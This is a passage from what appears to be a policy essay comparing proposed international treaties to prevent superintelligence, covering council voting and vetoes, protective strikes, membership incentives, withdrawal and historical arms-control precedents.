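Having the council settle disputes makes the process faster but less independent. The council approves inspections, chooses the agency's director, decides whether a state broke the treaty and picks the response. Its members are governments, and the dispute article doesn't require a member to step aside when it is accused. The problem could be worse under MIRI's longer proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which starts with only the United States and China on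 the council. If that council heard a dispute between them, the accuser and the accused would be the only judges.

Article XII lets a state act without waiting for the council. If it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, it may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

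The argument for this article is that a superintelligence might do irreversible harm while diplomats were still talking. But the acting state judges its own evidence, and a review cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or the deaths of people who worked there. If the attacked government believed it was innocent, it would probably deny that the action met the requirements, and it might retaliate immediately.

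The legal basis is also shaky. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. In the Nicaragua case, the United States pleaded self-defence on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours, and the ICJ rejected the plea two years after the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. A state planning a protective action could expect similar scrutiny, but probably too late to change its decision.

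### What a tribunal adds to an emergency power

If the commission could halt a training run by itself, the tribunal would not need to act fast enough to prevent a disaster. Chatham House points out that institutions can activate protocols agreed in advance without waiting for states to reach consensus, and an order to pause training could work this way. The tribunal would then check whether the commission had used its power properly. EU law already follows this order, since a company that challenges a European Commission decision must normally obey it while the case is pending, unless the judges suspend it.

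That check could make states more willing to give the commission an emergency power. A government might accept an order to stop a valuable project within hours if independent judges would hear its objections within weeks and could award compensation. Judges could also settle what the treaty's terms mean, such as whether a hundred linked data centres count as one. If the commission interpreted those terms alone, it could widen its own powers case by case.

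The treaty would have to specify what happens to a pause if the tribunal cannot sit. If pauses expired without a judge's approval, a state that wanted to train a dangerous system could block the appointment of judges and wait. If pauses continued by default, a state could block appointments to keep a rival's project paused. Letting judges serve until their successors take office would make both tactics harder. If the tribunal still could not sit, it would be safer for the pause to continue.

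## Who could join, and how would votes be counted?

*A Narrow Path* proposes an Executive Board modelled on the UN Security Council, where "major member states and supranational organizations" would have permanent seats and could each veto decisions. A Council would elect the board's other members by a two-thirds majority. An audience member quoted these terms in a question at the November 2024 webinar, and Wood published the question on dw2. The Council is presumably an assembly of all the member states, and the board presumably runs the commission, since the commission makes the rules.

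Most other terms of membership are unclear, including who the founders would be, what later entrants would have to accept, whether members could suspend a state that broke the rules, and how states would divide seats in the laboratory and the tribunal. It is also unclear what majority the board would need when nobody used a veto. Negotiators would probably reopen all of this anyway, because few governments will sign a treaty before they know how much their vote would count.

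How easily the board could act depends heavily on which states count as "major", since each one adds a veto. Suppose each permanent member would block one proposal in ten, independently of the others. With two permanent members, 81% of proposals would avoid a veto. With five, 59% would, and with ten, 35%. Real governments vote in blocs, so the decline would be less steep, but a long list of major states would still make the board slow.

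Some possible members are not ordinary states. The reference to supranational organisations must mainly mean the European Union, and France might want its own veto as well. Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province. One solution is the arrangement already used for nuclear inspection, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

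The two-thirds rule for elected members could also allow just over a third of the states to keep a seat empty. The UN General Assembly needs the same majority to fill the elected seats on the Security Council. In 1979 it held 154 ballots without choosing between Cuba and Colombia, and Mexico eventually took the seat.

### Ten states and two proposals

Suppose ten states have joined the treaty. State A holds 50 of their 100 units of computing power, State B holds 20, and the other eight hold 3.75 each. The eight small states propose that every member get an equal licence to the laboratory's results. Separately, A, B and two of the small states propose raising the compute threshold. Each proposal needs two-thirds of whatever the treaty counts, such as member states or units of computing power.

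| Rule | Backed by the eight | Backed by A, B and two others | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Passes (8 of 10) | Fails (4 of 10) | Nobody |
| Votes weighted by computing power | Fails (30%) | Passes (77.5%) | A |
| Double majority (states and weights) | Fails on weights | Fails on states | A |
| One state, one vote, with vetoes for A and B | Fails | Fails (4 of 10) | A or B |
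| Weighted votes, with vetoes for A and B | Fails | Passes | A or B |

Giving each country one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, favours small countries. Any seven members can decide a vote, so countries A and B could lose every time while owning 70% of the hardware. They might accept this on minor questions, but they would be much less likely to close their own AI projects because seven smaller countries voted for it.

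Weighted voting favours the countries that have the most of whatever the treaty bases the weights on. The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by how much money each country commits. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions by itself, because they need 85%. In the example, A and B together have 70% of the votes and can make decisions without any other country.

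Computing power would be a poor basis for weighting votes in an AI treaty. On the October 2025 figures in the blueprint for bridge powers, a treaty between the United States, China and the rest of the G7 would give the United States 78% of the votes, enough to pass anything alone. States could also gain votes by buying chips, which the commission should not encourage. Weighting votes by population or financial contributions would avoid that problem, though each would favour different countries.

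A double majority requires a proposal to pass both counts, with at least seven states and 66.7 units in favour. This rule stops both proposals in the example, but it treats the two large states very differently. A can block any proposal, because the other nine members hold only 50 units. B has no such veto, because A and any six small states hold 72.5 units. Any seven states that include A therefore pass the test on weights, so B's 20 units never affect the result, and B has exactly as much influence as a country with 3.75. China would be in B's position under the 2025 figures, so it would have good reason to insist on a veto.

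The EU has a partial remedy for one large state blocking the rest. Most decisions of its Council need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, but a proposal that misses the population threshold still passes unless at least four states oppose it. A similar rule would stop A from blocking proposals alone, but it would also make A less willing to join.

The effect of a veto depends on the voting rule it is combined with. If A and B have vetoes and the treaty otherwise counts each state equally, both proposals fail, and nothing passes without A, B and five of the small states. If the treaty weights votes instead, A and B can raise the compute threshold even if the other eight object. The quoted passage from the plan specifies the veto but not the voting rule, so we can't tell which of these positions smaller members would be in.

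### The nuclear agency and the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote and none with a veto. Every year the outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where all the agency's members meet, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The board decides on the budget by a two-thirds majority and on most other matters by a simple majority of those voting.

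This has allowed the board to act against the wishes of great powers. When it found Iran in breach in 2005, 22 members voted in favour, Venezuela voted against, and 12 abstained, including Russia and China. It made another such finding in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China both voted against, and under the rule in ControlAI's plan either could have blocked the finding.

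The board's method of choosing members would also help decide which countries count as "major". An AI commission could designate the countries with the most advanced AI and review the list each year. Countries could then gain or lose seats, whereas the permanent seats on the Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War.

Great powers may tolerate majority voting at the IAEA because they can still veto action once a case reaches the Security Council. A commission that could impose sanctions itself would require a much larger concession from its strongest members than the IAEA does.

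The Security Council veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for all substantive decisions. *UN Security Council Working Methods*, by Security Council Report, an organisation that monitors the council, counts 293 recorded vetoes since 1946. This count understates the veto's effect, because governments often drop a resolution when they expect it to be vetoed. *UN Executive Council*, a chapter on reforming the UN, calls the Security Council's make-up and veto perhaps the greatest weakness of the Charter, partly because the council is the only UN body whose decisions bind every member state.

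The General Assembly has tried to make vetoes more embarrassing. Since April 2022, it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to discuss the situation concerned, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The meeting cannot overturn the veto. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986 (Security Council Report, 2026), so embarrassment is clearly not enough to prevent vetoes. The meetings may still have had some effect, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members more occasions to use vetoes.

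Deadlock would also do more damage in an AI commission. Vetoing a resolution on sanctions usually leaves the old sanctions unchanged, but a compute threshold that stays the same becomes a looser limit as algorithms improve, by about 3.2-fold a year at the rate Ho and colleagues cite. A state that wanted looser limits could therefore get them by blocking every cut.

Suspension raises a similar problem. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it. At the UN, the recommendation must come from the Security Council, so a permanent member can veto its own suspension. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring members to abstain from votes on their own conduct. It should also suspend only the violator's votes and benefits, because if it suspended the state's obligations too, the treaty would no longer restrict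 or inspect that state's AI training.

### MIRI's two councils

MIRI has drafted two very different councils. The one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has fifteen seats, like the UN Security Council, but each member has one vote and none has a veto. The Security Council's five permanent members have reserved seats. A conference of all the parties, in which each party has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

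Most decisions, including surprise inspections, need a simple majority. Appointing or dismissing the agency's director needs two-thirds, as does granting an exemption from the training limits, such as one for medical AI. The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds of the fifteen, so they could choose a director against the wishes of all five great powers, and they would have a quorum even if the five stayed away in protest. Small countries would find this rule attractive, but it is hard to imagine the American, Chinese or Russian government accepting it.

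The draft also lets the director change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If members do not reach consensus within 24 hours, the decision goes to a majority of those voting. If ten members vote, six governments could decide.

MIRI's longer agreement would initially give power only to the United States and China, which would both have to consent to every proposal to act. Either country could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote, and the agreement has no assembly of all the parties. A training run above the monitoring threshold could not start until American and Chinese inspectors had each approved it in writing.

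Two governments can negotiate more quickly than fifteen, and no limit on AI will work if these two ignore it. The arrangement also handles approvals well, because vetoing a risky training run leads to delay, which is safe. It is less suited to emergencies, since the director of the technical body could lower a threshold for only thirty days before either government could let the old limit return. The other parties would also accept rules they could neither propose nor reject, although MIRI expects negotiators to decide who else joins the council.

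### An American majority

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes weighted votes in a note on an international project led by democracies. The project would eventually build superintelligence, which Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan forbids, but its voting rules are more detailed than most and show what the United States might want in return for joining.

A Narrow Path proposes nine founders. Five are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The paper leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making China more likely to join, and both could enter later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

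Each country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither trained large models without permission nor attacked members. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, however the other members' votes were divided. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to refuse a new member, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach that threshold, and the other founders together have barely enough.

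The note's main text says major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, but its draft treaty omits this condition. If companies bought all the shares on sale and those non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. Without the founders' condition, it could then take major decisions alone as well.

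Some of the project's safeguards do not rely on votes. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and divide them so that nobody could run them unless six founders agreed. These measures would probably restrain a determined majority shareholder better than a voting rule would, because the United States could more easily ignore a lost vote than decrypt a model without the other founders' parts.

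The note acknowledges that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to put some international check on American control. The group is modelled on Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a share of about 61%, and Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 capped any one member's votes on the board at 40%. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant founder can give up a majority. But the United States was sharing a telephone and television network, which is much easier to share than control over the most powerful AI.

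### Starting small without staying small

A small group of founders can agree quickly but has less right to make rules for everyone. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) and an Oxford institute found a similar tension in scientific assessments of AI risk, where including more people wins political support but makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. The tension would probably be greater in an AI treaty, because its members have to accept obligations as well as findings.

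Several proposals begin with a core group. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would let a few parties adopt its protocol first and aims to apply it to every country eventually. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests tiers for a less ambitious body. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions, countries new to the subject would join working groups, and others could observe. Tiers work well for technical cooperation but would be harder to defend in a treaty with sanctions, because countries in the lower tiers could face penalties for breaking rules they had no part in making.

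The person who asked about ControlAI's veto thought it would make wide compliance impossible and marginalize other states economically, and cited the 1946 dispute over vetoes that helped defeat the Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy. Whitfield's reply, also published by dw2, was that governments could agree on a treaty with vetoes much faster than on one without them. Whitfield therefore suggested a quick treaty sufficient for Phase 0, followed by a stronger one for the long term.

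Moving from the first AI treaty to the second would be difficult because states that hold vetoes rarely give them up. Any amendment to the UN Charter, for example, needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. When the council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, the new seats carried no veto. If the first AI treaty has no end date, states may never agree to the second.

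An expiry date on the vetoes would help. Forethought's draft treaty would give way to a permanent arrangement five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which its parties extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could keep its limits in force but let the vetoes lapse after ten years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew them. Great powers would dislike this, but less than having no veto at all.

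The treaty could also keep vetoes over relaxing a limit, where they do little harm, but remove them for routine tightening. The parties could authorise the commission to cut the threshold by up to a factor of 3.2 a year, enough to offset better algorithms. Each cut would stand unless two-thirds of the states voted to reverse it. In the ten-state example, A and B would need five other states to reverse a cut. Deeper cuts could go to the board, where vetoes would apply. The great powers would then know how far the threshold could be cut each year without their consent.

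### What the other countries would get

Most countries have no frontier AI, and if the treaty prevents a catastrophe, they will benefit whether they join or not. Safety alone therefore gives them little reason to sign. They would want something that only members receive, such as chips, money, access to AI systems or a say in the rules.

A country that did not invest might receive a modest sum. Half of the 10% of profits reserved for countries would be divided equally and half by population. If Forethought's project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and all 193 UN members were in good standing, Kenya, with about 56 million people, would receive around $600 million, or $11 a person. The United States would receive $520 billion, about $1,500 a person, but it would have paid for 52% of the investment and Kenya for none. Countries in good standing would get a share of the 10% even without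 joining, along with paid access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Membership would add the right to buy the most advanced chips, which may be worth more than the profits.

MIRI's drafts rely more on penalizing countries that stay out, by denying them unsupervised use of powerful AI chips. This would barely affect a country with no AI industry at first, since the rules apply only to clusters that cost around $500,000 or more, but the country could never build an industry of its own without joining. That pressure would probably persuade more countries to sign than the offer of a small share of profits. It would also give poorer countries reason to see the treaty as something richer ones had forced on them.

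Membership need not be expensive. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would divide costs using a scale based on the UN's, which charges each of the poorest countries 0.001% of the budget. If an agency spent $500 million a year, roughly the IAEA's regular budget, each of them would pay $5,000 a year. Council seats would be much scarcer. If 188 countries took turns in the ten elected seats, each would serve two years in about every 38.

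ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, suggests financial regulation as a model for requiring less of members. After the 2008 crisis, countries kept their own banking rules but agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. An AI treaty could similarly leave ordinary AI to national governments and cover only the most dangerous systems. This would make joining easier, but it would not give small countries much say. The Basel Committee, which writes the banking standards, has members from 28 jurisdictions, and many more countries apply its rules without being members.

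Small countries have more bargaining power than you would expect from their computing power. A company that cannot train a model in a member state will look elsewhere, and a single country with cheap electricity and no treaty obligations could host the data centre.

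## Could the institutions work without the consent of the United States and China?

A treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent, under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation in writing. If the United States stayed out, the commission could not order a company in California to stop a training run, and the tribunal could not hear a case against the US government.

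Two other kinds of law can bind states that never signed a treaty, but neither works against a great power that objects. A practice that nearly all states follow as a duty can become customary law, although a state that objects from the start is generally not bound by it. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, as in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States and China can each veto such a decision. If both wanted limits on AI, and Britain, France and Russia did not veto them, they could use the council to impose those limits on everyone else.

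Members could still act on their own territory and control their own trade. They could inspect an American company's data centre in Dublin, refuse to sell chipmaking machines to China, or ban AI services from non-member countries. They could not send inspectors to Texas without American consent, and they could lawfully use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

### What ControlAI assumes about the great powers

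The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not name the United States or China, or discuss starting with a smaller group of states. But the plan calls for coordination among states and gives "major member states" permanent board seats, which suggests that the great powers were expected to be members.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban. If a non-member tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti admits that Washington has minimal interest in international cooperation. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the proposed treaty that relies on national AI safety institutes would also need the United States, as well as China, to be effective.

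ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company, have also proposed a plan that starts without the United States or China. "Middle powers" would form a coalition and press the superpowers to join. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. On 2024 figures, the EU and India together would just meet both tests. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the economic test but have only about 9% of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, which have little control over the supply of AI chips.

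### What would survive in each case

If every G7 country except the United States joined the treaty and China stayed out, the commission would oversee about 6% of the AI computing power held by the G7 and China, based on the October 2025 figures in the blueprint for bridge powers. That share would rise to about 22% if China also joined, or to about 83% if the United States joined instead.

| Membership | Commission | Joint laboratory | Tribunal |
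|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay out | Licenses and inspects members; watches outsiders from a distance | Can do safety research, but has no monopoly | Hears disputes among members |
| Only the US joins | Covers most computing power and the main chip suppliers | Could lead the field, with China as a rival | Can judge the US but not China |
| Only China joins | Covers a minority of computing power | Probably starts behind American companies | Can judge China but not the US |
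| Both join, then one leaves | Keeps its records but loses access to the leaver's data centres | May lose staff, secrets and machines | Can finish earlier cases if the treaty allows it |

With both powers outside, the commission would mostly supervise countries that were not close to building superintelligence. It could still watch the United States and China, for example by satellite. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. These images show where a data centre is and how fast it is growing, but not whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

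The joint laboratory would lose its ban on competitors, which is most of the reason for letting it exceed the limits that bind everyone else. It could still study existing models and test safety methods. The tribunal would lose its most important cases. In 1954 the International Court of Justice declined to decide who should receive gold that Germany had taken from Rome during the war, because the answer depended on whether Albania had broken the law, and Albania had not consented to the case. If a member asked an AI tribunal to condemn an American training run, the tribunal would probably have to refuse for the same reason. It could still check whether members had followed their own rules before they imposed sanctions.

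If the United States joined but China did not, the coalition would include the world's leading AI companies and, through American allies, nearly every important chip supplier. This arrangement is closest to Miotti's proposal. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt by the leading country alone would probably not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The coalition would have to slow China before it caught up.

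If only China joined, American companies could keep their lead while Chinese companies accepted limits, so it would be odd for China to agree. But China can assemble an international organisation without the United States. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The founders include China, Russia and Brazil. The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, so its creation is little evidence that these countries would accept inspections. The organisation could also compete with the commission for members.

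### When a member leaves

The red-teaming study of China pointed out that a state with its own supply of advanced chips loses less by leaving a treaty. When the study appeared in 2025, China struggled to make leading chips at scale, so losing access to foreign ones would have hurt it. That loss would hurt much less once China's own factories could replace them. The treaty could therefore become weaker at deterring withdrawal over the years, even if every member obeyed the rules.

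MIRI proposes strict terms for leaving. Over 12 months, a withdrawing state would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could lead to superintelligence. If it later raced to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take "protective actions" against it. The duty to neutralise clusters has a better legal basis than a demand on a country that never joined, because the withdrawing state accepted that duty when it signed. The members' right to use force afterwards is still doubtful because a treaty cannot override the UN Charter.

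A state may also ignore a treaty's exit terms. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. An AI treaty should require a state that resumes a suspended withdrawal to give the full notice again, though that would not stop a government that had already decided to cheat.

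It would help more to limit what a departing member could take with it. Members could adopt Forethought's idea of spreading data centres and encrypted models among several countries. They could also use chips that stop working when a licence expires. A state that made its own chips could avoid the licences, but it would still need other members' agreement to run the encrypted models.

A tribunal can sometimes keep its authority after a member leaves. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant. The arrest depended on a government that was willing to carry it out. A government that had left an AI treaty to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its own officials.

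### What a coalition could withhold

The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes the fullest case that a treaty can work even if some countries don't join. The coalition it proposes would deny those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, restrict their access to raw materials, and ban imports of their AI services. Members would get supervised use of the coalition's computers, and poorer members would also get technical help. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, when costs are highest and the fewest countries share them.

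Under the proposed rules, members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach, supervise or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest, and one who reported it could get asylum. The coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. These measures are sensible because few people know how to advance the best AI systems, and a handful of them could greatly help a weak programme.

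These measures would put heavy pressure on a small country that stayed out. But MIRI expects both the United States and China to join early, and relies on other countries' dependence on trade with them. Its argument therefore doesn't cover whether the institutions could work without either country. All of the measures would be weaker if those two stayed out.

Chipmaking equipment gives other countries their best leverage. Miotti names three companies that advanced chips depend on, and two of them are outside the United States and China. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best chips. MIRI adds that two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. But ASML's machines use a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could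 stop production too. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea also depend on American military support. An embargo against China would be easier to arrange and already partly exists. China has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines, yet it had the world's second-largest stock of AI computing power in 2025.

An embargo also leaves an outsider with the chips it already has. MIRI expects these stocks to shrink as chips fail and go out of date. The table shows how long different outsiders would need for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's. It uses the blueprint's chip counts for the United States and China and assumes that each chip performs 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The last column also assumes that a tenth of the chips fail every year and that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold every two years.

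| Outsider | Chips at the start | Time needed now | Time to match that model after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 27 days | 3.5 hours |
| China | 231,000 | 125 days | 16 hours |
| A small state | 1,000 | 79 years | 155 days |

Algorithms could improve more slowly than this, especially if most countries restricted the research. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage. Still, an embargo that begins after a great power has bought its chips cannot do the commission's job. An embargo would delay a small state, and the length of the delay would depend on controlling research as well as hardware.

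The EU already uses **market access** to influence foreign companies, which must follow its AI Act to sell there. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that this can do much to change AI development abroad. The EU has delayed enforcement several times, and an American developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask its government to threaten retaliation. Leicht also thinks the method works best when few politicians are paying attention, which is no longer the case with AI. If members banned AI services from non-member countries, companies that need foreign customers would lose income, but a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons could replace it. Members would meanwhile lose access to the best AI, including tools for defending their own computer networks.

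Sanctions have the same problem on a larger scale. MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can punish states that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The Security Council also imposed the main sanctions on both countries with American and Chinese votes, so they show what is possible when the great powers agree. Smaller countries would find it much harder to isolate the United States, which accounts for about a quarter of the world economy.

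A coalition could encourage other countries to join by reserving the joint laboratory's discoveries for members. But if the laboratory found a better way to control AI, outsiders building the most dangerous systems would need it most. It would make sense to publish safety methods, except where publication would also make AI more powerful, and to reserve medicines and other commercial products for members. Access to those products would be a weak incentive for a country whose own companies could make similar ones.

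### Keeping the coalition together

The middle-power plan tries to strengthen these levers by having members use them together. An outsider that crossed a published red line would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Because all members would act at once, the outsider could not easily single out one country for retaliation. As membership grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, and each superpower might eventually fear that the other would join and leave it isolated.

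One critic replied that the United States could offer rewards or make threats to members one at a time. A co-author of the plan agreed this was a problem and suggested very heavy penalties for members that gave in. Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what it would take to influence American development, but considers it infeasible because it offers no way to back down and creates large rewards for a member that defects. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so an offer to restore that trade could strongly tempt a Dutch government to defect.

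Leicht also argues that campaigns from abroad to restrain American companies damage the reputation of AI safety in the United States and make later agreements harder. On this view, middle powers should prepare their own societies for AI, for example by improving their defences against cyberattacks. That would help them whatever the great powers did, but it would not prevent superintelligence. A coalition could prepare for AI and also try to prevent superintelligence, although the same officials would often have to choose which to do first.

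### Threatening to stop a project by force

Under the multi-sovereign deterrence strategy, which also proposes shared off-switches for the joint laboratory's computers, states that could not compete in AI might warn in advance that they would act to stop any one country's AI that could threaten everyone else's security. France and the UK would have leading roles because they have nuclear weapons and are on better terms with the United States and China than those two countries are with each other. They would form an open coalition with other European states, perhaps starting with a group as small as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

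The coalition would announce deliberately vague thresholds, such as AI taking over much of AI research outside a common framework. A state that crossed one would face market restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage. In an extreme case, the coalition could fire conventional missiles at data centres.

The best argument for this strategy is that stopping a project may be much easier than matching it. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and a weaker state could damage one without an AI industry of its own. An early warning might also persuade a great power to negotiate while it was still unsure of winning the race. The alternative could be worse, because Russia or China might make the same threat later, with less notice, if it thought American AI was about to make its nuclear forces useless.

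But the strategy depends on consent more than it appears to. The shared off-switches would work only if the United States and China let other countries control them, and computing power could be moved into jointly supervised facilities only if both countries agreed. If they refused, the coalition could only apply outside pressure, backed by the threat of attack.

That threat is hard to believe, because a French strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed ally. The strategy's author observes that Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not led to nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine was already defending itself in a full-scale war. The author also guesses that France would be unlikely to act before AI had automated much of AI research, which may leave little time. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. It would also fail the test in *A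 Narrow Path*, because countries would be accepting a limit under threat of missiles rather than coordinating on one.

### If one outsider succeeds

MIRI accepts the objection that a coalition might persuade almost every country to stop and still fail, because one reckless project outside the treaty could undo the sacrifices of every member. It adds that partial membership could make things worse, because the most careful countries would slow down while the least careful continued.

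An example with invented numbers shows when this objection matters most. Suppose that over 20 years the United States has a 60% chance of building superintelligence, China 40%, and everyone else together 5%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that somebody builds it is then about 77%. If everyone else joins a treaty and obeys it, the figure falls only to 76%. If their pressure also reduces each great power's chance by a quarter, it falls to 61.5%. If the United States also joins and obeys, but the pressure on China has no effect, it falls to 40%.

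A coalition without either power would therefore be worthwhile only if it influenced them, and its members' own promises about what not to build would hardly matter. Such a coalition would at least avoid most of the harm that MIRI fears from partial membership, since few of its members would be giving up a lead. MIRI's concern applies much more to a treaty that only one of the two powers had joined.

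The objection is also weaker if superintelligence is difficult to build. Pressure that delayed an outsider by five years would give researchers five more years to learn how to control superintelligence. A delay is a poor substitute for the 20-year halt in *A Narrow Path*, but it would still be useful if researchers used the time well.

### Treaties that went ahead without great powers

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest precedent in ambition. The United States proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, and offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to lose its veto over punishments. On 30 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The authority was never created.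 The large majority was not enough without the Soviet Union, which was also able to build the bomb and tested one in August 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better with an incomplete membership. It came into force in 1970, but France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. Inspectors worked in other countries in the meantime. The absence of France and China did some damage. In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, and dropped the sales only after American pressure. As this episode also shows, the treaty survived because the United States and the Soviet Union were both members and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

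India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty could fail in a few countries and still make the world safer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with superintelligence, which could kill everyone if anyone outside a treaty built it. Even one failure may therefore be too many for an AI treaty.

The landmine ban is probably the best case for acting without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, which opened for signature in 1997, but more than 160 countries did, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States also largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, although it had no legal duty to. Each mine a member destroys can no longer injure anyone, so the treaty does good in proportion to its membership. The benefit of a ban on superintelligence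 would not be proportional to its membership in this way.

An outsider's behaviour has weakened even the landmine ban. Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Members of an AI treaty could also leave if a neighbour outside it gained a military advantage.

The International Criminal Court has more legal reach over outsiders. It can try a citizen of a non-member for crimes committed on a member's territory, and in March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from Ukraine. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's officials in 2025. An AI tribunal could adopt the same territorial rule and hear complaints about what American or Chinese companies did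 inside member states. If its judges used the rule against a powerful government, they should expect similar non-compliance and sanctions.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is the clearest warning. It took effect in January 2021 and more than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has. The treaty may add to the stigma attached to the weapons, and its members have accepted duties to help victims of nuclear tests, but it has not led to the dismantling of any warheads. A superintelligence ban that included only countries with no prospect of building superintelligence would start in much the same position.

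### Where governments stood in late 2026

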